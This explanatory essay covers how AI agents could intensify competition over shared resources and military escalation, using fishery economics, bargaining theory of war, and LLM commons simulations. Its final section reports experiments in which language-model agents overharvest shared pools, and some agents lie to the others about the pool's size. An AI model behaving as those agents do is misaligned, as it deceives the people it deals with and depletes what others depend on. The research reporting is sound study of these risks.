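# How advanced AI could worsen competition over shared resources and military escalation

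## Conflict, shared resources and escalation: the basic ideas

States, firms and people compete for things they share, such as fish, grazing land and river water, and sometimes the competition turns into fighting. Some AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could make both worse. They are mostly concerned about AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could worsen existing risks of conflict by sharpening competition over common resources or escalating military tensions. It adds that they could also bring new kinds of conflict, such as more sophisticated coercion and extortion.

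Advanced AI would not have to malfunction to worsen conflict. Two agents that faithfully serve rival owners will pursue those owners' conflicting goals, so Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict. Most of the ideas for judging whether AI could worsen conflict therefore come from economics and political science, and many are decades older than any AI agent.

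### A broad definition of conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap and partly clash, that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. This means that at least one party could have done better without making anyone else worse off. Overfishing a lake is a conflict in this sense, because every crew would catch more over the years if they all fished less. War is too, because both sides would have been better off reaching the same final settlement without the deaths. This common feature allows researchers to analyse fisheries and wars with the same tools.

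The definition is broad, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other writers use the word "conflict" more narrowly. One of their own examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Under the definition, both this and a nuclear war count as conflict. The definition can also leave out cases that most people would call conflict, because it covers waste and not injustice. Suppose a strong state threatens a weak one, and the weak one hands over a province without fighting. There may be no other outcome that would make the weak state better off without making the strong one worse off, in which case the surrender lies on the frontier and does not count as conflict.

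A fish stock declines over seasons and people can count it, whereas a military crisis may last days and involve a few governments that hide their military capabilities. Because of these differences, how AI agents behave when they share a fishery is weak evidence of how they would behave in a military crisis, and vice versa.

### Social dilemmas and shared resources

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. The best-known version is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table applies it to two fishing fleets, using the same order of preferences that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used for states.

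| | Fleet B holds back | Fleet B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fleet A holds back** | A gets its 2nd choice, B its 2nd | A gets its 4th choice, B its 1st |
| **Fleet A overfishes** | A gets its 1st choice, B its 4th | A gets its 3rd choice, B its 3rd |

A does better by overfishing whether or not B holds back. B reasons the same way, so both overfish and end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. Jervis notes that selfishness is the only rational response in a single round. When the same parties meet repeatedly without knowing which meeting will be the last, restraint can be the better choice, because each can respond later to what the other did.

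Jervis also describes a gentler game, the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau. If the hunters trap the stag together, they all eat well, and each of them prefers this to any other outcome. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Cooperation can fail even without greed, because a hunter who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit first. AI could change the payoffs in such games, above all by helping people overcome the technical, legal and social barriers that now make selfish behaviour difficult.

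Fisheries, pastures and aquifers are common-pool resources. Many people can draw on them, few can be kept out, and what one user takes is lost to the others. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of such a resource inevitably ruin it, which he called the "tragedy of the commons". Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that this ruin is not inevitable. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, she reported that simply allowing people to talk to one another reduces overharvesting and raises everyone's earnings, although game theory predicts that such talk should make no difference. She also drew on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always protect resources better than users do.

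Communities have a mixed record of managing shared resources. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes many self-governing communities that managed local resources well over long periods, and others that did nothing while their forests and inshore fisheries declined. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues) counts large resources that depend on international cooperation, such as cross-border river basins and large marine ecosystems, among the hardest cases. Depletion is therefore possible but not inevitable, and anyone who predicts that AI will empty the commons has to explain why the arrangements that often prevent this would stop working. AI could change the cost of taking each additional unit, which drives the fishery model in the next section, and the cost of monitoring who takes what.

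### The security dilemma

States face a dilemma even when none of them wants anything the others have. Jervis observed that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows and alarm nobody except burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them, correctly in Jervis's view, but they often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

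Jervis argues that the severity of this dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he assesses with two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. If it can spend less, an arms race tends to settle down, because each reaction is smaller than the step that provoked it. The other question is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to absorb a blow. The second condition is whether people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without looking like an aggressor. Combining the two conditions gives Jervis four "security worlds", and the most dangerous is the one in which attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the weapons apart.

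Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the conditions themselves. In 1914 most European decision-makers expected a short war that the attacker would win. Once war seemed likely, each side wanted to move first and knew that the other did too. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this would happen, they would have rushed for their own trenches. At sea, everyone understood what mines and submarines could do to an attacker, and the navies stayed on the defensive from the start.

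AI could shift the advantage towards either attack or defence. Because much of military AI is software, outsiders may find it harder to tell what it is for than what a fort is for.

### Why states fight although war is costly

The security dilemma explains fear and arms races better than it explains war, as Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If one state arms and its frightened neighbour attacks, it is unclear why the two did not negotiate instead, since the first state did not want a war. The same puzzle applies to wars in general, because war is destructive and both sides know this beforehand. In principle, they could agree now to whatever settlement the war would produce and avoid the losses. Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon considered the second cause very important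 in practice, but he set both aside to ask how war could occur between rational governments that take all the losses into account.

In his example, two players have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

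In the general version, the stakes run from 0 to 1, state A wins a war with probability *p*, and *c*A and *c*B are each side's costs of war relative to the value of the stakes. If both states are neutral about risk, they both prefer a deal to war whenever it gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The costs of war create this bargaining range, so it exists whenever war has any cost. The proof assumes both sides recognise that there is a single true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. It also assumes that leaders do not take risks for their own sake and that they can divide the stakes.

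If AI let machines do the fighting and the price of war fell from $20 to $5, the range would shrink to the splits between $45 and $55. Because some splits remain, cheaper war does not by itself make rational states fight in this model, but it leaves much less room for error.

Fearon's first answer to the puzzle is private information, which can lead the two sides to misjudge their chances. If both players are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Even with less confidence, if war costs each side $20, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent. If war costs each side $5, the threshold is 110 per cent. Sharing information may not correct these estimates, because a government that exaggerates its strength or resolve may get a better deal, so its rival has reason to doubt even a true statement.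 Fearon discusses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, before which many Russians held Japan's army in contempt. He cites a historian's suggestion that Japanese secrecy may have contributed to this contempt, while the British, as Japan's recent allies, had a more accurate view. AI could help each side learn more about the other by improving surveillance and analysis, or it could leave one side less informed by giving its rival a lead that the rival keeps hidden.

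A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side is mistaken. Both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but one of them will later have reason to break it, and no authority can make it comply. Fearon's leading example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one that cannot commit to how it will act once it is stronger. AI could change how fast power shifts between states and how well each can check that the other is keeping a promise.

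He found his remaining answer, indivisible stakes, logically sound but not very convincing. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, for example, and a dispute over which one led to the Franco-Prussian War. Yet states have sold territory, as France did with Louisiana and Russia with Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. Rivals could draw lots for the throne and avoid war if they could trust the loser to accept the result. AI could at most change how many workable trades and side-payments negotiators find.

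Fearon himself concluded that this leaves essentially two mechanisms. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) cautioned that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, claims about AI and war are claims about odds, and a single crisis that ends peacefully is little evidence of whether AI has made crises more dangerous.

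### Kinds of escalation

Governments usually reach war in steps, rather than by choosing between a deal and a war as the players in Fearon's model do. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. It is deliberate when leaders intensify or widen a conflict on purpose and know that the other side will see it as escalation. It is inadvertent when leaders choose a step but misjudge how the other side will see it. For example, a government disperses its aircraft to protect them, and its rival sees preparations for an attack. Escalation is accidental when nobody in charge chose the step, as when a sensor fails or a unit fires without orders.

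The kind of escalation matters because the remedies differ. Better advice might restrain a leader who is about to escalate deliberately, but it does nothing about a faulty sensor. AI also blurs the boundaries between kinds of escalation. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a commander who switches one on has chosen to use it but has not chosen each attack. If it hits the wrong ship, the result is partly a decision and partly an accident. AI could change how many steps happen without a human choice, and how long people have to notice a mistake before the other side responds.

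### The case that AI could reduce conflict

Every variable named so far could also change in ways that favor peace, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. They write that AI systems could search a larger space of possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. In a crisis, frightened people are bad at absorbing large amounts of information quickly, considering many possible outcomes and giving calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems, if robust enough, could have significant advantages over human decision-makers in a crisis because they can do all three.

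These benefits seem to address Fearon's causes unevenly. Monitoring directly addresses commitment problems, since a state can more safely accept a promise it can check. A calm adviser helps mainly with irrational leadership, which Fearon set aside. Private information is harder to deal with, because a mediator, human or artificial, learns much of what it knows from parties that have reason to distort the truth. Hammond and colleagues also see promise in new ways for AI systems to make credible commitments and show one another how they work, but they say many of the existing results are still very much theoretical.

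Hammond and colleagues' main reason to doubt that AI will reduce conflict is that the selfish incentives behind a conflict also give each party a reason to adopt AI for its own advantage. Systems that overcome human cooperation problems may also create more complex ones among themselves, much as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other. This does not refute the hopeful case, which Hammond and colleagues did not set out to weigh. They say that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of systems with many agents. A good deal probably depends on who controls the technology. If two rivals both accept an AI system that reads satellite images to check compliance with an arms treaty, it helps each of them trust the deal. If only one of them has the system, the other may reasonably see it as a tool for finding its missiles.

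## How cheaper extraction depletes a shared resource

Scarce fish are expensive to catch, which gives a fish stock some protection even where nobody manages it. Once another day at sea costs more than the catch will sell for, the boats stay in port. Any technology that makes fish cheaper to find weakens that protection. Economists have modeled this since the 1950s, and the model applies to AI just as it applied to sonar.

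### The Gordon–Schaefer model

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents drawing on a simulated energy reserve, describes the model as a combination of two papers from 1954. Gordon, an economist, showed that competing users of an unregulated resource use up the whole surplus it could have provided. Schaefer, a biologist, modeled how the stock grows.

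Suppose the fish stock *S* grows each year by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *K* is the largest stock the water can support and *r* is the rate at which a small stock grows. Growth peaks when the stock is half of *K* and is low when there are few fish to breed or the water is nearly full. A fleet with effort *E* (such as days at sea) catches *qES*, where *q*, the "catchability", is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If fish sell at price *p* and a unit of effort costs *c*, the fleet's yearly profit is *pqES* − *cE*.

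Under open access, where nobody owns or regulates the resource, boats join while fishing is profitable and leave when they lose money. The number of boats stops changing when a unit of effort earns what it costs, or *pqS* = *c*, so the stock settles at *S* = *c*/(*pq*). The growth rate *r* does not appear in this formula, so other things equal, a slow-breeding species is fished down to the same level as a fast-breeding one.

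In this example, *K* = 100, *r* = 0.5, *p* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, and a better fish-finder doubles *q* from 0.01 to 0.02.

| | Open access, *q* = 0.01 | Open access, *q* = 0.02 | Single owner, *q* = 0.01 | Single owner, *q* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 40 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| Yearly harvest | 12 | 8 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Effort | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Yearly profit | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 8 |

Under open access, the fish-finder eventually halves the stock and cuts the harvest by a third, and the fleet makes no profit either before or after. Profits boom in between, because when the device first arrives, the existing fleet of 30 boats catches fish at a rate of 24 a year from a stock that replaces only 12, and half of its revenue is profit. That profit draws in more boats until the stock has fallen so far that the profit is gone. No skipper can refuse the device, because at a stock of 20 a boat with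 the old equipment takes in only 0.2 for every 0.4 it spends.

A single owner benefits from the same device. Profit rises from 4.5 to 8, the harvest goes up, and the work needed falls by a third. The owner leaves more fish in the water because they will breed and because a larger stock lowers the cost of next year's fishing. If the owner values future years as much as the present one, the stock stays above 50 however cheap fishing becomes, though an impatient owner would let it fall lower. The "owner" can be a state, a company or one of the self-governing communities that Ostrom studied. Whether the technology helps or does harm therefore depends on who governs the resource.

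Better technology can also raise the catch under open access, at least for a while. At *q* = 0.005, the example settles at a stock of 80 and a harvest of 8. Doubling *q* raises the harvest to 12, but doubling it again returns the harvest to 8 and leaves the stock at a quarter of its initial level. *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections* (Scherrer and Galbraith, 2020) describes the same reversal in world fishing. Better gear and navigation made the great growth in twentieth-century catches possible, but they become a cause of decline once fleets catch more than the ecosystem can produce.

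The open-access stock depends only on the ratio of cost to catchability. An AI route planner that halved the cost of a day at sea would therefore deplete the stock as much as a fish-finder that doubled the day's catch, even if its makers sold it as a way to save fuel.

The model assumes that each user ignores the future, which is a strong assumption. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review later work in which a few forward-looking users can sustain a resource without a regulator if they value future harvests enough, but deplete it if they are impatient. The formula therefore suits an ocean with thousands of boats better than a lake with four. It also assumes that the catch per day falls in proportion to the stock. This is wrong for fish that bunch together, so a crew that can find the last dense school may not notice scarcity until very late.

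### Rising fishing power in real fleets

Fisheries scientists call the steady improvement in boats and gear "technological creep". *Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of equipment from engines to electronics, estimates that catchability rises by an average of 3.2 per cent a year and says that managers often ignore this increase. According to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years, pressuring stocks*, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly examined more than 50 studies and estimated 2 per cent. Scherrer and Galbraith use 5 per cent because that rate best reproduces the historical world catch in their model. They argue that most direct estimates are too low because they count only some of the improvements. Fishing power doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent and in about 14 years at 5 per cent.

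The world's fishing fleet also grew, from 1.7 million vessels in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015, according to a reconstruction by Rousseau, Watson and colleagues (2019) in *Evolution of Global Marine Fishing Fleets and the Response of Fished Resources*. Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now, but it's harder to catch fish* (2019) reports that the share with motors rose from 20 to 68 per cent over the same years, while the catch per unit of effort fell. In North America and Western Europe, however, fleets shrank slightly and the catch per unit of effort rose. This is roughly what the model predicts for better-governed waters, although a comparison of whole continents cannot separate the effect of regulation from other differences between them.

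In a Norwegian lobster fishery, better traps hid a decline in the stock for four decades. Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022), in *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, interviewed people about the traps in use since 1928 and then fished with the old and new designs side by side. The oldest type caught 0.22 lobsters per haul and the newest 0.88, mainly because a second chamber stops lobsters from escaping. A falling catch rate usually warns that a stock is shrinking, but the uncorrected catch-rate index rose by 8 per cent between 1980 and 2019. After correction for the better traps, it fell by 57 per cent.

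The open-access model assumes that users care about cost, so boats stop coming and the stock steadies once fishing no longer pays. Commercial fishing for the lobsters no longer pays, but recreational fishers, who do not need to make a profit, kept investing in better traps and by 2008 accounted for about two-thirds of the effort and catch.

French tuna crews in the Indian Ocean set out drifting rafts that attract fish and carry satellite buoys. Tidd, Floc'h and colleagues (2023), in *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity*, estimate that technology raised the fleet's productivity on floating objects by 3.6 per cent a year from 1992 to 2019, and by 8 per cent a year after 2007. Productivity on free-swimming schools rose by only 2.1 per cent a year. Yellowfin tuna were assessed as overfished in 2021, years after the regional commission first set a catch limit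 to rebuild them, so a limit does not guarantee that a stock recovers. Rapid technical change also does not deplete every species it affects, since skipjack, which the same boats catch, were not overfished.

Scherrer and Galbraith simulated the world's fish and fleets up to 2100, with catchability rising by 5 per cent a year and the climate warming. Without regulation, the catch fell about 60 per cent from its peak by mid-century. With weak regulation, it held up until about then, then collapsed, and by 2100 less than 3 per cent of the original fish biomass remained. Profits stayed healthy for decades as fish stocks declined. Strong regulation, at the level needed to match Alaska's well-run fisheries, kept biomass near 30 per cent for most of the century, but biomass began to fall towards the end. When they froze technology at its 2020 level, weak and strong regulation had similar results.

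They call this a "Red Queen race", in which regulators have to keep improving just to stay where they are. Their scenarios assume that regulation is equally strong everywhere and never changes, so they illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast what will happen. Historical catches have not shown the sharp peak and crash that the simulation produces under worldwide open access, which suggests that existing rules already have some effect.

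### AI-assisted fish finding

None of those figures measures AI. The nearest well-measured case is probably the echosounder buoy, which reports how much fish is under a raft so that a crew can choose where to sail without going to look. The French tuna fleet adopted these buoys around 2012. *Quantifying the increase in fishing efficiency* (Wain, Guéry and colleagues, 2020) compared catches made with and without them and found a gain of 2 to 2.5 tonnes, or about 10 per cent, each time the net went out. The gain came from letting crews skip small schools and go for big ones, as the buoys did not make a haul more likely to succeed.

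Evidence on AI itself is thinner. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Aquaculture, Processing, Safety, and Traceability*, a review, describes a trawling system that learned by trial and error to adjust its operation and routes, and raised the density of krill in the net by 8.4 per cent. The trade magazine World Fishing reports that Catchwise, whose software combines past catches, vessel positions and ocean conditions on one map, claims a 6 per cent gain in efficiency over 3,800 trips, including fuel savings. One of its founders says that AI predictions do not work at sea unless they are combined with skippers' experience.

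In the worked example, a 6 per cent rise in catchability would lower the open-access stock from 40 to just under 38. Two or three years of the usual gradual gains in fishing efficiency would have the same effect. On present evidence, AI continues this long-running trend.

AI could still speed up the trend, because software spreads faster than hardware. Norwegian fishers took decades to replace their traps, whereas Catchwise reports that the number of skippers using its software grew from about 30 to more than 300 within a year, with no new engine or equipment on board. Larger projects are under way. *FISH-AI*, a project at the Norwegian university UiT, aims to forecast fishing grounds 7 to 14 days ahead instead of 2 to 3. FiskerForum reports that the owners of 18 of the world's largest freezer trawlers are contributing data to a model that would predict where horse mackerel gather. Neither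 project is yet evidence of a larger catch.

The same techniques help the people who enforce the rules. Welch et al. (2024) describe AI as a critical tool for mapping fishing fleets. *Predicting Illegal Fishing on the Patagonia Shelf from Oceanographic Seascapes* (2020) presents an algorithm that predicts with 69 to 96 per cent accuracy whether a Chinese vessel off Argentina is fishing illegally. At 69 per cent, it would misclassify nearly a third of vessels, so it could help a coastguard decide where to patrol but would not prove a case. Skippers buy fish-finders because they are profitable, but enforcement depends on governments deciding to fund patrols.

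### When effort was the only limit

Many shared things have no regulator and survive because overusing them is a nuisance. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town. A person could have done this by telephone, but it would have taken an afternoon and some embarrassment. The assistant can do it in minutes with almost no effort from the user, while each restaurant left with an empty table still loses that table's trade for the evening. In the fishery model, this means *c* has fallen almost to zero, so people keep taking until almost nothing is left.

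Hammond and colleagues describe the restaurant case as very low-stakes and then apply the idea to banks. Banks can pay many depositors less than they could earn elsewhere because moving money is tedious. AI assistants would end this by constantly comparing accounts and switching between them, which Hammond and colleagues call "hyper-switching". If interest rates rose and assistants moved everyone's savings in the same week, banks would lose cheap funding they had counted on keeping for years, and the remaining depositors would have reason to leave before their bank got into trouble. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) also warns that hyper-switching could destabilise markets that would otherwise settle into cooperation.

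Neither work reports a bank run caused by assistants, so this remains only a possibility. Fast switching would also benefit savers, because banks would have to pay them more. The danger depends on how many assistants move deposits at once, and deposit insurance would remove part of the reason to run.

Congestion and depletion are both social dilemmas, but congestion ends soon after the crowd leaves. People competing for restaurant tables get in one another's way, but all the tables are available again the next evening. Overusing a fish stock, a forest or a slowly refilling aquifer does lasting damage, because what people take this year reduces what can grow back next year.

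### Crowded servers and power grids

The clearest measurements of AI crowding a shared facility come from websites. AI companies use programs called crawlers to copy pages and images in bulk, partly to train their models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of automated collection. Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. Human readers mostly visit popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages that have to come from its central servers.

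AI crawlers burden smaller projects more. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, said in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month, costing it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. When it blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic for downloaded files fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200. These reports come from the organisations that pay the bills, and a crawler that did not repeatedly download unchanged files could have collected the same text for much less.

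Copying an encyclopedia article leaves it intact for the next reader, so the article is not a common-pool resource. Crawlers do take server capacity from other users, but that capacity recovers when the crawlers stop, so this is congestion rather than depletion. Lasting damage could occur if volunteers give up or if sites put their pages behind logins to keep crawlers out, because both readers and AI companies would later have less open material.

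Power grids show a similar problem with much larger sums of money. By late 2025, companies had asked ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new loads, mostly for data centres. ERCOT's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Nobody expected all the projects to be built, because developers can propose the same project in several places and build wherever they get approval first, much as a diner might book tables at several restaurants. Here people file the requests, and AI contributes only by increasing the demand for data centres. Planners who cannot tell real projects from duplicates may build too little, or build too much and leave other customers paying for the excess.

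Grid capacity is not a true common-pool resource either, because an operator can refuse to connect a customer and, unlike a cod stock, capacity can be expanded by building another power line. Until recently, though, the queue for grid connections was close to open access. A 2025 Texas law tries to change that by requiring applicants to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose duplicate requests. The fishery model applies directly if data centres draw cooling water from an aquifer that farmers also pump.

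### Whether scarcity leads states to fight

Governments sometimes send warships in disputes over fish. The standard example is the Cod Wars between Iceland and Britain. Iceland, which depended largely on fish exports, extended its exclusive fishing limit to 12 nautical miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Each time, British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limit and the Royal Navy protected them. In the last two disputes, Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets, and ships on both sides rammed each other. None of the disputes led to war. Both countries belonged to NATO, Iceland could threaten to close an important American base, and Britain backed down all three times.

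Scarcity partly caused the confrontation, since the herring off Iceland had collapsed in the late 1960s and the cod looked likely to follow. But fish had been scarce elsewhere without countries sending frigates. Here the law of the sea was unsettled, so a country that successfully enforced its claim might end up owning the fish. Iceland succeeded, and in 1982 a United Nations convention gave coastal states rights over resources out to 200 nautical miles, which turned a large part of the world's open-access fishing into national property. State ownership did not by itself end overfishing. Iceland's own fleet grew to replace the British boats, and in 1984 the government introduced cod quotas for individual vessels.

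The Cod Wars fit a wider pattern. The political scientists Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Brandon Prins found in 1999 that most military confrontations between established democracies since the Second World War concerned fisheries, maritime boundaries or other marine resources. Such states threaten each other over fish but do not go to war. Argentina's coastguard sank a Chinese trawler in 2016, and that did not lead to war either.

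Scholars have argued over the link between scarcity and war since the 1990s. Thomas Homer-Dixon, one of the best known of them, concluded in 1994 that environmental scarcity seldom causes wars between states and contributes more to violence inside poor countries, by displacing people and weakening governments. He also thought states had fought more over oil and minerals than over fish, forests or water because they can turn the former into power more easily. If he was right, the rivalry over chips and the minerals in them is more like an arms race than like competition over a fishery.

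Nils Petter Gleditsch objected in 1998 that much of this research covered only cases where scarcity and violence were both present. Such cases cannot show whether scarcity makes violence more likely, because they leave out the dry and crowded places that stayed peaceful. In the same year, Aaron Wolf examined 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994 and found only seven in which water was even a partial cause. Governments had meanwhile signed thousands of water treaties. The most recent war over water he found was between two Mesopotamian cities about 4,500 years ago.

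Fearon's model of war suggests that states have little reason to fight over fish or water, because both are easy to divide and a war would normally cost more than either is worth. Keeping to a deal is harder, and cheaper extraction could make it harder still. The 1976 settlement, for example, let about 24 British trawlers into Icelandic waters at a time. A treaty that limits the number of boats allows more fishing as each boat improves, and the side that loses fish may conclude that its neighbour is cheating when the neighbour has only bought better software. AI-driven depletion looks more likely to cause arrests, collisions and broken fishing agreements than war. These incidents still matter because some of them will happen between states that already distrust each other.

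### Prices, quotas and access limits

Any remedy has to either make users take into account the harm they cause others or stop them from taking more than an agreed amount. The worked example can be used to compare these two approaches.

A tax on each fish lowers what the boats earn, which raises the stock at which they stop coming. The tax has to take about 43 per cent of the price for an open-access fleet to leave 70 in the water, as a single owner would. It then brings in 4.5 a year, the same as the owner would have earned. If catchability doubles and the tax stays the same, the stock falls to 35. The tax would have to rise to 67 per cent to keep the stock at 60, the new best level. Scherrer and Galbraith likewise argue that fines and social pressure have to grow continually as technology improves.

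Limits on effort, such as a cap on boats or days at sea, weaken even faster. A cap of 15 units keeps the stock at 70 while *q* is 0.01, but once *q* doubles, the same 15 units reduce it to 40, even if everyone obeys the cap. A quota of 10.5 fish avoids this because it limits the catch directly, however crews find the fish. Alaska has relied mainly on strict quotas. Since the late 1980s, its fishing pressure has stayed near 30 per cent of the level that would give the largest sustainable catch, despite better equipment. But regulators have to set quotas from estimates of the stock, and better technology distorts those estimates, as the Norwegian lobsters showed. Regulators also have to detect cheating, which is probably where AI can do the most good in fisheries.

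The simplest remedy for congestion is to restore some of the expense or effort that AI removed. A restaurant can ask for a deposit, and the Texas study fee does much the same for the grid. Some open-source projects now make each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before a page loads. One reader hardly notices this, but the computing adds up for a crawler requesting a million pages. However, the puzzle also burdens people with old phones, and a rich company can pay for the computing.

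Limited evidence suggests that incentives also work better than instructions on AI agents. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, simulated farmers who irrigate and fish along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Building a tax into the game's payoffs shaped behaviour more effectively than telling the language models to be altruistic or balanced. The study simulated only one river, and the version with the tax also used a different method to choose the farmers' actions, so the tax may not account for the whole difference.

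All of these remedies determine who gets the resource as well as how much of it survives. Hammond and colleagues warn that ungoverned agents could leave shared resources inaccessible to all but a few powerful actors, but a badly designed quota or price can do that too. In the worked example with the better fish-finder, moving from open access to a single owner triples the stock, raises yearly profit from 0 to 8, and halves fishing effort from 20 to 10. The crews who lose their work have little reason to support the change unless they get a share of the profit.

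## How AI agents behave when they share a resource

The fishery model shows what happens to a resource when its users ignore the future. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI agents ignore it too, by giving small groups of them a simulated lake, pasture or battery to share. Most of these agents are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer, reason and plan in words. Many groups have destroyed the resource they depended on. The agents may have been bad at working out the consequences, put too little weight on later rounds, or simply followed selfish instructions. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and better models would probably not fix all of them.

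### The GovSim test

Much of the later work builds on a test called GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake that supports up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately decides how much to catch, then sees what the others took and discusses it with them in ordinary language. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months. The researchers also applied the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute.

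Together, the agents can catch half the fish in a full lake every month, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock. The table shows the stock at the start of each month if each agent takes 10 tons and if each takes slightly more.

| | 10 tons each | 11 tons each | 12 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 2 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Month 3 | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Month 4 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
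| Month 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total catch in 12 months** | **600** | **195** | **160** |

If each agent takes one extra ton a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month, and if each takes two, it is empty in the third. Agents who take two extra tons end up with 32 tons each, compared with 120 for those in the restrained group. The gain from restraint is unusually large here because the fish left in the lake double each month, and few real stocks grow that fast. On the other hand, fishing costs nothing, so scarcity doesn't protect the fish as it does in the Gordon–Schaefer model.

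The models of 2024 mostly failed to keep the shared resource going. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each setting, with copies of the same model playing all five agents. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did, and four of those took everything in the first month of every run. All these models are now well out of date, so their scores are mainly useful as a baseline for experiments that change the conditions.

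### Poor arithmetic about the future

A group may empty a lake because its members cannot work out how their catch will affect it. Piatti and colleagues checked this by separately testing the models on skills such as predicting next month's stock and calculating the largest sustainable catch. Models with better scores made the resource last longer. Scores for choosing a sustainable catch on their own, without the group, accounted statistically for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time, although even the best model chose correctly only about 30 per cent of the time. This correlation does not prove that better arithmetic made the resource last longer, because larger models are better at most things.

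Changing the prompt, the written instructions a model receives, gave more direct evidence. The researchers added a line to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. The line applies universalization, the idea in moral philosophy of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. But it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they otherwise had to calculate, and having that number may have helped as much as the moral reasoning did.

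Some later models can do the arithmetic and still empty the pool. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120. The pool doubles after each round, up to $120, and collapses if less than $12 remains. In the basic version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the other versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the rest have taken. This agent is either a "boss", who has the same $30 limit, or a "king", who can take everything that is left. Some kings can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, based on five runs per figure.

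| Model | All equal | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borah also gave these six models arithmetic tests. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount every time, yet its groups collapsed within a round or two when they had a king. o4-mini spotted every false announcement about the pool, but its groups collapsed anyway. The share the leader took predicted a group's survival much better than the test scores did.

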